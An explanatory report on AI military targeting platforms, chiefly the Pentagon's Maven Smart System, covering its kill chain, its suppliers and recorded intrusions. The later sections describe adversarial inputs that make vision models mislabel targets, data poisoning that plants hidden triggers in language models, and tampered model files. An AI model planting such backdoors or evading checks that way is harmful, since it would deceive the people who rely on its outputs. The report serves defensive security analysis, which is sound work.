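# AI targeting systems as targets for hackers and foreign states

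## What is an AI targeting system, and what is it connected to?

An AI targeting system is software that uses AI models to find, rank or match military targets for people to act on. AI models are programs that acquire their abilities by training on large amounts of data. Armed forces want these systems because their satellites, drones and radio receivers collect far more material than analysts can look through. The best documented example is the Maven Smart System (MSS), the main AI-enabled intelligence and targeting platform of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War). The American data-analysis company Palantir builds MSS. US forces relied on it in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

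Such a platform is also worth breaking into because it holds much of what a military knows about both its enemies and itself, and because people act on what it shows them, sometimes within minutes. How exposed it is to hackers and foreign states depends on its components and who supplies them.

Maven started out much smaller, as a project to run AI over drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, dates its approval by the deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, to April 2017. By the end of that year, the team had given its first algorithms to special operators in Somalia, who found them useless and disconnected them. Even after the software improved, more than half of its detections there were wrong. Google, an early partner, let its contract lapse after employees protested. Palantir's prototype for a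 dedicated platform beat rival designs and became MSS. In 2020, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting. Strictly, "Maven" is the wider programme and MSS is the platform, but officials and reporters call both "Maven".

### One target, from sensor to strike

Targeting is a sequence of steps that soldiers call the kill chain. People collect information about an area, detect an object in it, identify the object, choose a weapon, approve the strike, carry it out, and assess the result. Before Maven, each step tended to have its own software and staff.

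Suppose the target is a mobile missile launcher parked beside a road. The launcher is invented, but the steps follow *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the fullest public account of the platform, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper relies largely on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Manson's interviews, so it describes the system as its maker and customer present it.

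Drone video, satellite images and intercepted radio traffic flow into the Maven Smart System, which displays them on one map. In 2024 the deployment at US Central Command, which runs US military operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications among the feeds that Maven combined for that war. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) adds social media and data brokers, companies that trade in personal information.

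An AI model goes through the drone video and draws a yellow box around the launcher on the user's screen. The project began as a way to automate this step. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

A human analyst then checks whether the box really contains a launcher, and confirms or rejects the label. The analyst can call up a radar image or an intercepted signal for the same spot without leaving the map. This check used to be the slow part, and sometimes meant carrying printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its first years, has said that his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

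Once the launcher is a confirmed target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. For this comparison, MSS also has to hold the locations, capabilities and limits of friendly forces, and information about civilians in the area. It can also lay out a course of action. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that this covers the direction of attack and the munition.

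The user picks an option and orders the strike in the same interface. Human officers are supposed to review every target before that order goes out, though critics doubt how thorough a review can be at Maven's pace. An aircrew or a missile battery then carries out the strike, and the user watches the result through drone and satellite footage. According to Klare, the system can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. If the launcher has survived, it goes back on the list and the process repeats.

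Each step uses the output of the one before, so an early error can carry through to later steps. On the first day of the Iran war, a US cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Central Command's preliminary assessment, intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. Whether AI played any part is unclear, and officials told *The New York Times* that human error was the likelier cause. On this account, an outdated database entry was enough to cause the strike without any intruder.

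### Vision models and language models

Two quite different kinds of AI do the work in that sequence.

A computer-vision model learns from many pictures in which people have marked the tanks, trucks or radars, then marks similar objects in new pictures. It outputs only each object's location in the image and a label. It can make mistakes even when no one interferes with it. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, cites reporting that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and about 30 percent in snow. Newer models have very probably improved on this, but the Pentagon does not publish current figures.

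A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is trained on web text, books, computer code and other material. It generates text, so it can answer questions, summarise reports or draft plans. MSS users reach these models through Palantir software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP. CSIS describes three AIP tools, based on Palantir's documents. Maven Threads lets users ask questions about documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can access an organisation's own information. Maven Logic lets staff without programming skills build functions that run on a language model. A separate feature helps officials work out what intelligence they may share with foreign partners.

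Vision models and language models also work together. Sean Batir, Maven's former chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Pentagon's imagery agency, told Manson that a language model can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from vision models. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but nobody has published the measurement behind this estimate.

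Vision models and language models differ in two ways that matter for security. First, they take in different inputs from the outside world. A vision model takes in whatever a camera is pointed at, while a language model takes in documents, typed questions and the output of other software. Second, a vision model's mistakes are easier to spot. An analyst can compare a wrong yellow box with the image beneath it, but a fluent summary of several thousand detections is much harder to check, because checking it properly means redoing the work the model was supposed to save.

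Palantir can also swap the language model. Until 2026 MSS ran on Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, which then fell out with the Pentagon over limits on military use. By September, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael said that Maven had moved to other models months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

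### How big Maven has become

In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend MSS to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as space (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Two years later every combatant command had it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands and organisations (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

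Published user counts for the Maven Smart System are fairly consistent. CSIS cites a reported total of more than 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, and from these it derives roughly 80,000 a year later. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, giving about 50,000 for January 2026 and over 100,000 for September. At Palantir's doubling rate, the 2025 figure would have grown to about 50,000 by January and 127,000 by September. The counts therefore support the claimed growth, though it may have slowed a little.

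MSS is commonly credited with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Strike counts also depend on how many aircraft and missiles are within range, so the increase is not all due to MSS. An earlier comparison isolates the software's effect somewhat better. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

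According to Stanley, staff used to do this work in "about eight or nine systems", moving detections between them by hand, and now do it in one. Six months later, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gave the earlier number as "six, eight, ten". Stanley now wants to bring supply and procurement data into the same architecture, to prepare for wars that last months.

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS become a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. A programme of record is formally approved and has its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for MSS and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. A platform with permanent funding and 100,000 users is difficult to withdraw, even if someone finds a serious flaw in it.

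Other armed forces have also adopted AI targeting systems. NATO bought its own version of MSS from Palantir in spring 2025. Israel's military has used AI to recommend targets in Gaza, most famously with a system called the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew).

### Five terms from computer security

A *compromise* is unauthorised access to a system, or unauthorised control over what it does or shows. If a stranger learns your email password and reads your messages, your account is compromised. It is usually worse if the stranger also sends messages in your name.

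The *attack surface* of a system is all the points at which an outsider could try to enter or influence it. Maven's includes its data feeds, its user accounts and the channels through which suppliers deliver updates. Combining eight or nine systems into one gives the Pentagon fewer programs to repair and watch, and the old ones surely had security flaws of their own. But an intruder in one of the old systems reached only one step in the targeting chain, and the staff who moved data between systems had some chance of noticing something odd.

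Data and software have *integrity* if no one has altered them without permission. If someone changes the dose on a prescription from 10 milligrams to 100, the patient is in danger even though no information has been stolen. In a targeting system, secretly changing a coordinate or a label could do as much harm as a leak.

In a *supply-chain compromise*, an attacker reaches a target through a supplier, product or update that the target trusts. Similarly, a burglar could get past an office's excellent lock by stealing the keys from its cleaning company.

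A *backdoor* is a hidden or reserved way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. Many hotel-room safes have one. The guest sets a private code, but the manager has another that opens every safe in the building, in case guests forget theirs. The guest's security therefore depends on who else has learned the manager's code.

### Who else is involved

An intruder interested in Maven, or in a system like it, need not begin with the Pentagon, because the platform depends on several outside parties:

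- Sensors and data sellers. Satellites, drones, radars and radio receivers supply most of the feeds. Some material comes from commercial sources that no military controls, such as social media and data brokers.
- Cloud hosts, which run the data centres where the software and the models live. Mazol says that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial centres, and the department is asking Congress to fund government-owned ones that contractors would operate.
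- Software integrators, which join everything together. For MSS that is Palantir, to which an August 2026 memo steered up to $244 million of work without competition, according to Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*. The US Army's new battlefield data platform, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), an early version of which drew an internal security warning in 2025, has more hands in it. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, leads its shared data layer with Palantir and a smaller firm called Raft, as U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) sets out.
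- Model makers, among them OpenAI and xAI for language models and various vendors for computer vision. A supplier can vanish for reasons that have nothing to do with war. After Google left Project Maven, another company maintained its algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work.
- Allies, which both receive and hold the product. With Maven's help the 18th Airborne Corps passed Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in a single day, and the disclosure feature in MSS sends approved intelligence straight to partners' networks.

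## What could an intruder gain, and what break-ins are on record?

An intruder in an AI targeting system could read or alter the data it holds, or stop it from working. Computer-security specialists call these attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability. They need different skills and leave different traces, so the public record covers them unevenly, and almost all the publicly known cases involve reading data.

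### Reading, altering and disabling

Suppose an officer on the launcher's own side can see the American map. From the yellow box, the officer learns that the Americans have found the launcher parked beside the road and that its crew should move. If the entry rests on an intercepted radio call, the officer also learns that the Americans can listen to that radio, and the whole army can change its codes. The ranked weapons and approved orders show which strike comes next, and from where. If a second launcher does not appear on the map, it is well hidden and its crew can stay put.

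An enemy could also use the Maven Smart System's data on friendly forces as its own target list. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, judged that intelligence collection was probably the greatest continuing cyber risk that Russia posed to Ukraine. One danger was live location data that would let Russia strike Ukrainian units with valuable Western weapons. They added the condition that Moscow must also use what it collects effectively. A moving target's position is out of date within hours, so a spy agency that needs a week to translate and sort what it collects gains little. Breaking into a targeting system would save the spies much of that work, because the system sorts and combines the material itself.

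An intruder who can change entries as well as see them could add a false target, remove a real one or mislabel something, all without tampering with the AI itself. A false target could lead an army to waste a missile or hit a house. Deleting a real target, such as a missile launcher, could protect it from attack. If a friendly convoy is labelled as an enemy, an army may fire on its own side. The outdated map entry behind the Minab school strike was apparently an accident, but a deliberately false entry could do as much harm.

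Altering one entry also gives commanders who learn of it reason to doubt the others, and they may stop using the system until staff have checked it. At the pace of the Iran war, checking every pending entry by hand could take longer than the battle. An adversary might get part of this effect by falsely claiming to have broken in.

Disabling the system does the most harm in the middle of a battle. A targeting cell of 20 people cannot then go back to the method that once took 2,000, because it no longer has the staff.

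An intruder who only reads data, and does so carefully, can stay for years. Altering anything could prompt an investigation, and causing an outage certainly would. An intruder with good access in peacetime therefore has a strong reason just to watch and to save any sabotage for a war.

### Why one platform is a bigger prize

Merging many feeds into one platform could leave a military more or less exposed, depending on a few quantities that outsiders don't know. Invented numbers can show how those quantities interact.

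Suppose that eight systems each run a 5 percent risk of a serious break-in every year. The chance that an intruder gets into at least one of them is about 34 percent, but a single break-in yields only an eighth of the data. If they were merged into one system with the same 5 percent risk, break-ins would be much rarer, but each would yield all the data. The average yearly loss is the same either way.

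That balance holds only if the merged data are worth no more than the separate pieces, and the Pentagon merged them because they are worth more. A radio intercept may place a voice near a road, a satellite picture may show a shape under a net, and a supply record may show fuel going to the same spot. Each of these alone supports only a guess, but someone who has all of them has found a launcher. If merging doubles the value of the data, the Pentagon must halve the yearly risk, to 2.5 percent, to be no worse off than before.

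It might manage that, since a large programme can pay for better defenders. But a more valuable target attracts more capable attackers, who will spend longer trying to get in. The calculation also assumes that an intruder inside the platform can see most of it, which depends on how strictly the platform limits users to the data they need.

### The Cloud One breach

The US Air Force made a similar choice in 2017, when it began Cloud One, a shared platform for its software built on the data centres of Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet. On 27 November 2026 Reuters published *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026). Three people familiar with the matter confirmed the breach to the reporters, and two of them said that staff had discovered it "within the past month or so", during work to upgrade the platform.

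The next day, the Associated Press (AP) published a less alarming account, which ABC News ran as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). Its single anonymous source dated the intrusion to early 2026, called it a minor nuisance, and said that it had affected no classified or mission-critical system and that the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had already dealt with the threat. The AP story doesn't say when the intrusion was discovered, but if it is right about the start and Reuters is right about the discovery, the intruders may have gone unnoticed for half a year or more.

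According to the AP, Cloud One is used for operations, logistics, maintenance records, weapons tracking and personnel data. Reuters names two of its applications. Cloud-Based Command and Control collects air-defence radar and other feeds from across North America. The Theater Integrated Combat Munitions System tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations around the world.

Of the two, Cloud-Based Command and Control is more like an AI targeting system, since it also combines data from many sensors into one picture. An adversary with access to the munitions system could watch stocks of a particular missile move from one base to another and learn something about what the Air Force was planning. Neither news agency reported that the hackers reached either application, and they could have breached the platform without doing so. There is also no public report that they reached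 the Maven Smart System or any other AI targeting system.

One of Reuters' sources called a breach of Cloud One "a big deal". The AP's source may well be right that the intruders reached nothing classified, but much of what Cloud One handles, such as pay, maintenance and logistics, can be sensitive without being classified. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they stole anything. Investigators have called in Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, and two White House councils are also looking into the incident.

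Official statements do not settle whether hackers breached the Air Force's Cloud One. The Air Force declined to comment on specific systems. Inquisitr's *Hackers breach Air Force's Cloud One, sources tell Reuters* (2026) reports that when the news agency AFP asked a defence official whether hackers had got in, the official neither confirmed nor specifically denied it, and replied that the department's systems were "safe, secure". According to the same article, NBC News reported that the breach may have exposed sensitive data.

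Two of Reuters' sources added that the discovery had led to disruption across the platform. Nobody has reported that the intruders were trying to cause an outage. But an intruder who only wants to read data can still cause one, because defenders who discover a break-in often have to shut down parts of a shared system while they search it. On a platform with scores of applications, many users then lose service at once.

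### Drone video over Iraq

Insurgents in Iraq captured live video from American Predator drones without entering any computer. *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009), published in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the drones, which cost $4.5 million each, sent the video over an unprotected communications link. The insurgents intercepted it with programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost $25.95. People ordinarily used SkyGrabber to pick up music and videos that others were downloading, according to the *Christian Science Monitor*'s *SkyGrabber*.

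Military officials said that the insurgents had not been able to get into the Predator system or disrupt its video. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* objected to the word "hack" because it had led people to imagine fighters seizing control of armed aircraft. The objection is fair, since the fighters had only picked up pictures that the drones sent unencrypted. But they could still see whom the Americans were watching, as could an intruder able to read the data in a targeting system. The *Journal* said only that this could have helped them evade or monitor US operations.

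The Pentagon acknowledged the interceptions and had known about the weakness for years. *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009) cites a report that senior officers had dismissed the risk in 2004. A defence official called the weakness an old issue that the military had "taken care of" (*US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents*, 2009), but the *Monitor* wrote that the Pentagon was still taking steps to encrypt the video.

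### An artillery app and captured tablets

The alleged break-in that comes closest to an AI targeting system involved a much simpler program, an Android app for crews of the D-30, a Soviet-era howitzer. Yaroslav Sherstuk, an officer in Ukraine's 55th Artillery Brigade, wrote the app. The app cut the time crews needed to process targeting data from minutes to under 15 seconds, and Sherstuk told reporters that about 9,000 soldiers used it.

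In December 2016 the American security company CrowdStrike announced that it had found an infected copy of a phone app that Ukrainian soldiers used to aim D-30 howitzers. According to its report *Danger Close* (2016), a hacking group that it calls Fancy Bear, and links to Russian military intelligence, had spread the copy on Ukrainian military forums from late 2014 through 2016. The hidden program, X-Agent, could collect a phone's communications and rough location, and CrowdStrike reasoned that Russian forces could use this to find the guns. As support, it cited a figure that Ukraine had lost over 80 percent of its D-30s, a higher share than for any other artillery piece.

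CrowdStrike had taken the loss figure of 80 percent from a Russian blogger, who had derived it from the yearly force estimates of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. When the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America (VOA) asked IISS about the figure, the institute rejected the inference. VOA's *Think Tank* reports that IISS had lowered its count mainly because it had reassessed the numbers and moved some units to another category, and that most of the drop came before the fighting began in 2014. Days later CrowdStrike revised its report. VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017) describes how the company replaced 80 percent with 15 to 20 percent and deleted the sentence suggesting that the malware may have contributed to the losses.

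CrowdStrike stood by its finding that the malware was in the app. Others have also disputed this, with weaker arguments. Ukraine's defence ministry denied that hacking had caused any losses, and Sherstuk called the report "delusional", but both had reputations to protect. Pavlo Narozhnyy, a technical adviser to the military, conceded that a compromise was possible in theory but argued that someone would have noticed it. The cyberwarfare consultant Jeffrey Carr objected that people outside Russia had obtained X-Agent's source code, so its presence in the app could not show who put it there. If Carr is right, the case against Fancy Bear is weaker, but the infected file remains unexplained.

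Even if CrowdStrike's account is right, the malware alone could not have aimed a gun. *Use of malware to track and target Ukrainian artillery units (2014-2016)*, a summary from CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, notes that the separatists still had to fly drones to find exact positions. The app's data might have let them attack more often and more precisely. The evidence shows at most that someone infected a targeting app to spy on its users. It is unknown whether anyone died as a result.

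In August 2023 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, described a more direct attempt. Russian forces had captured Ukrainian army tablets on the battlefield, and hackers tried to use the tablets' existing access to enter the armed forces' system for exchanging combat data. The SBU found nearly ten pieces of malware for extracting information from the system. The agency blamed Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, and said it had blocked the attempt before the hackers learned where Ukrainian forces were and what equipment they had.

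American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies analysed the malware, which they named Infamous Chisel, and backed the attribution in a report. NSA's *Government Agencies Report New Russian Malware Targets Ukrainian Military* (2023) announced the report on 31 August. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, said the malware could give outsiders access to a device, scan files, monitor traffic and periodically steal sensitive information. The news site CyberScoop reported that the malware also searched for particular Ukrainian military applications, which the allied report did not identify.

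The attribution is stronger than in the artillery case, because several governments studied the malware and agreed on its origin. However, the claim that the defence succeeded comes mainly from the defender. CISA describes a campaign against devices that Ukraine's military used, and such a campaign can steal a good deal from individual tablets even if it never reaches the central system. The case also shows that an enemy can get a working entry point by capturing a tablet. Because armies lose tablets, every one at the front is part of the attack surface.

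### Hacked cameras

Intruders can also read surveillance that armies and police do not run themselves. Of the cases here, the clearest account of deaths resulting from an intruder's access to surveillance is a 2018 case that the US Justice Department's inspector general described in 2025. A hacker working for the drug cartel of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán watched the US embassy in Mexico City, identified an FBI official, and obtained the official's call records and phone location. The hacker also used the city's cameras to follow the official and see whom the official met. According to the FBI, the cartel used this information to intimidate potential informants and witnesses, and in some instances to kill them.

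Hacked cameras may also have helped to guide missiles. In November 2025 Amazon's security researchers reported that hackers linked to Iran's intelligence ministry had gained access to live camera footage from Jerusalem on 17 June of that year. Iran fired missiles at the city six days later. Israeli officials said at the time that Iran was using hacked cameras to adjust its aim. The researchers also described another Iranian group that had looked up a particular ship's location days before Houthi forces in Yemen fired at it, without success. Amazon's evidence linking the hacking to the attacks is mostly their timing. The Israeli statement supports the link in the Jerusalem case, though Israel was a party to the war.

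A targeting system that takes in feeds from cameras like these also takes on their weaknesses. The hacker in Mexico City learned who the FBI's informants were without breaking into the FBI.

### Has anyone altered targeting data?

The cases are unevenly spread across the types of gain. The "altering" category covers changes to the data that soldiers use to find or hit targets.

| Case | Reading | Altering targeting data | Disabling |
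|---|---|---|---|
| Predator video, Iraq, revealed in 2009 | The Pentagon acknowledged it | Officials said the insurgents could not enter the system | Officials said the insurgents could not disrupt the video |
| Artillery app, Ukraine, 2014 to 2016 | CrowdStrike alleges it, Ukraine denies it | No allegation | No allegation |
| Army tablets, Ukraine, 2023 | Malware designed for it; Ukraine says it blocked access to the central system | No allegation | Ukraine reports other attempts on its command system |
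| Cameras, Mexico City and Jerusalem | The FBI and Amazon report it | No allegation | No allegation |
| Cloud One, United States, 2026 | Unknown | No allegation | Disruption followed the discovery |

The public record appears to contain no proven case of an intruder changing targeting data. The artillery app comes nearest. If CrowdStrike is right, someone changed the software itself, breaching the integrity of a program that helped soldiers aim. But CrowdStrike's published findings are about collecting messages and locations. They do not include wrong firing data, which gun crews would probably have noticed when their shells landed in the wrong place.

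Cases of hackers disabling systems are better documented outside targeting. Sandworm, the unit the SBU blames for the tablet malware, cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in the winters of 2015 and 2016. So at least one group interested in military data systems has also shown that it can and will shut down other systems.

No cases of altered entries are on record, probably in part because such tampering is rare. Changing an entry requires deeper access than reading it, and enough knowledge of the system to make the change believable. It also risks losing a source of intelligence that may have taken years to acquire. A state that wants its enemy to hit the wrong place has simpler methods, such as inflatable decoys.

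The rest may be an effect of secrecy, which hides some gains better than others. A blackout is public within minutes. Spyware eventually turns up on a device that a security company can study. A target changed by an intruder looks like an ordinary mistake, and militaries make many of those and investigate them privately. Outsiders could not tell an outdated map entry from one that an intruder had changed.

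The lack of public reports is weak evidence that intruders have never altered targeting data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they had done so three times and that each case had a 10 percent chance of becoming public. There would still be about a 73 percent chance that none had become public. If three attacks had instead disabled targeting systems, each with an 80 percent chance of becoming public, that figure would be less than 1 percent.

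Secrecy also delays news of the cases that do become public. Five years passed between the reported dismissal of the drone-video risk and the newspaper story about it. By the AP's dating, the Cloud One intrusion stayed out of the news for most of 2026. It became public because people spoke to reporters without permission. Fewer people would know about a breach of a more sensitive system, and they would face more severe penalties for talking.

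Those who do speak often have a stake in the answer. CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers, and Ukraine's defence ministry needed its gunners to trust their equipment. The AP did not say where its source works, so readers cannot tell whether "minor nuisance" is the verdict of an investigator or of someone whose department was at fault. *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (2023), from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reports that experts had reached no consensus on the war as a whole. Their evidence was early and incomplete, and some counted Russian cyber activity while others looked for its effect on the fighting. In the artillery case, analysts could likewise examine the infected file, but to learn whether it led to the loss of any Ukrainian guns they would have needed Russian targeting records, which Russia has not released.

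## What new weaknesses do AI models add?

The infected howitzer app was ordinary software, so analysts could take the file apart and find the spy program inside it. An AI model is harder to inspect because it is mostly a long list of numbers, often billions, that training has adjusted until the outputs look right. Engineers can only partly predict from these numbers how the model will respond to a given picture or sentence. An adversary may therefore be able to change what a model does without leaving a suspicious line of code, and sometimes without breaking into a computer.

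Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for early-stage research, said in 2024 that AI systems have the flaws of ordinary software and add new classes of their own (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024). An adversary might show a targeting platform's vision model a misleading object, corrupt the data a model learns from, alter the finished model, plant instructions in text that a language model reads, or steal the model. CSIS's public description of the Maven Smart System (MSS) is detailed enough to show where each of these concerns would arise, but it is not evidence that MSS has any of these flaws.

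### Misleading inputs to vision models

A vision model learns which pixel patterns tend to go with the label "launcher". These usually come from the tube and wheels that a person would look for, but the model may also have picked up on the mud or the road. Someone who knows the patterns can add something to the scene that changes the model's label, while a person would still see a launcher. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers had shown by 2014 that they could manipulate AI through its inputs.

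Turek described two ways to make AI software misidentify an object. Attackers can add noise to the sensor data, which usually means they already have access to the feed. They can also put a specially designed sticker on the object, which requires no network access. In Turek's example, the software labels a tank as a school bus.

The launcher's crew would most like the software to draw no yellow box around the launcher. Analysts check the boxes, and a missing box gives them no reason to look. Extra boxes also do harm. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, lists flooding a system with false detections among the things an attacker might now want. If analysts have 500 false launchers to reject, they will take longer to reach the real one.

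A wrong label can also pass from one AI system to another. CSIS describes a Palantir blog post from March 2026 in which MSS took in detections from an outside AI system and made them available to language-model assistants, so that users could ask questions about them. In another example, an assistant used detections from drone sensors to recommend next steps. A user may read the assistant's sentence about a school bus without looking at the picture. The answer can then be only as good as the outside system, whoever built and tested it.

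DARPA ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to develop defences against attacks that deceive AI models. According to DARPA's *GARD*, earlier defences tended to work only against the particular attack their designers had in mind. Researchers from IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago and elsewhere built a public testbed for defences and a collection of images for measuring how well deceptive objects work against detection software in the real world. By March 2024 DARPA had passed some of the defences to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which now also oversees MSS. Turek called them "state-of-the-art". The Pentagon wrote in its budget documents that existing techniques had "proven brittle", and it asked for no further money because the programme was ending. Neither Turek nor the budget documents gave a figure for how often the new defences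 fail.

Some researchers doubt that the threat was ever as large as the literature made it look. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that many attacks that hide objects from AI are impractical, because the attacker has to know a great deal about the model and get the altered object in front of the sensor in the right way. Older tricks are often cheaper and work better. For example, a crew can hide a launcher in a barn, which works against any model and against human analysts.

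Zhang and colleagues also recommend combining different kinds of sensor, since a sticker that misleads a camera is unlikely to mislead a radar. MSS already collects radar, video and intercepted signals, which helps, but the protection depends on how it combines them. If software compares the camera's result with the radar's and raises an alarm when they disagree, the sticker probably fails. If the software shows the radar image only on request, the analyst must first suspect that something is there. The map CSIS describes, on which users can move between sensor types, could support either arrangement.

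### Data poisoning

Data poisoning is corrupting a model's training data so that the model later malfunctions. A crude attack, such as swapping labels, makes the model worse, and its makers will probably notice. A more careful attacker plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger, a particular feature the attacker chose in advance. In a 2017 experiment that Smith and Ingram describe, a model recognised stop signs correctly unless they carried the researchers' mark, in which case it labelled them as speed limit signs.

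How an attacker could get at the training data depends on the model. Vision models need labelled pictures of military equipment, which relatively few organisations produce, while language models learn largely from the public web, where anybody can publish. For years, researchers were reassured by the assumption that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of a language model's training data, which would be an enormous amount of text.

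In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute in London published an experiment testing that assumption. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the larger models received proportionally more clean text. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase, an effect that is harmless and easy to measure.

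A hundred poisoned documents did not reliably create a backdoor in any model, but 250 did so at every model size, even though the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly one in 29,000 of the smallest models' training tokens and one in 620,000 of the largest models'. Davies and Gal (2025), two of the researchers, conclude in their summary, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that attackers may need only a small, fixed amount of text.

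The result is less alarming for a targeting platform than it sounds. Users would notice gibberish within seconds, and it is unclear whether a similar number of documents could teach a model something subtle, such as leaving one unit out of a summary. Earlier work had found complex behaviours harder to plant. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for commercial models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters. An attacker would have to get the documents into the training set, the backdoor would have to survive the further training that companies give a model before release, and the trigger would have to appear inside a classified system. But the experiment does weaken the argument that a large training set protects a model, because adding more clean text did not dilute the effect of the poisoned documents.

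Smaller datasets deserve more attention for this reason. The same researchers found similar weaknesses in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a finished model to a task. An armed force would be fine-tuning if it adapted a commercial model to its own reports. Image models could be vulnerable in a similar way. MSS users confirm or reject the labels that vision models propose, and developers commonly use such verdicts to improve the next version. If the Pentagon does this, a person who could enter false verdicts for a few months could corrupt the training data.

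There is no public case of an enemy poisoning a military model. DARPA treats the risk as theoretical, confirmed only under controlled conditions. The obvious defence is to check the training data. A careful team can do that for a few thousand labelled pictures of launchers, but nobody can read everything that goes into a language model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and ready-made models on which AI development relies. The remaining option is to examine the model after training.

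### Tampered model files

A finished model is a file, and an attacker who can change the file doesn't need to touch the training data. The simplest change is to hide ordinary malicious software in it, since some model file formats can carry code that runs when someone loads them. Of the five weaknesses, this one has some of the clearest cases from outside the laboratory. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, and people were still finding them there a year later. Smith and Ingram say the problem persists partly because developers care more about performance than about security.

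These files attacked the computers of the people who downloaded them and, as far as is known, did not change any model's output. They are also easier to defend against than files that do, because the malicious part is code. Scanners can look for it, and many AI tools have a safe mode that blocks it from running.

A change to the numbers inside a model is harder to find than malicious code. An attacker could alter them so that the model labels one kind of launcher as a truck but leaves its other labels unchanged. A reviewer who opened the file would see the same sort of numbers as before, none of which means "launcher". An antivirus program would find no malicious code, and the software around the model would still load and run it without errors.

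Testing the model on pictures can also miss a backdoor. Suppose, as an invented example, that the trigger appears by chance in one picture in a million. Testers who run 10,000 pictures would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If the model gets about 5 percent of pictures wrong anyway, that failure would be one of roughly 500 mistakes, and nothing would mark it as sabotage. Real attackers would be harder to catch than this example suggests, because they would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to have photographed.

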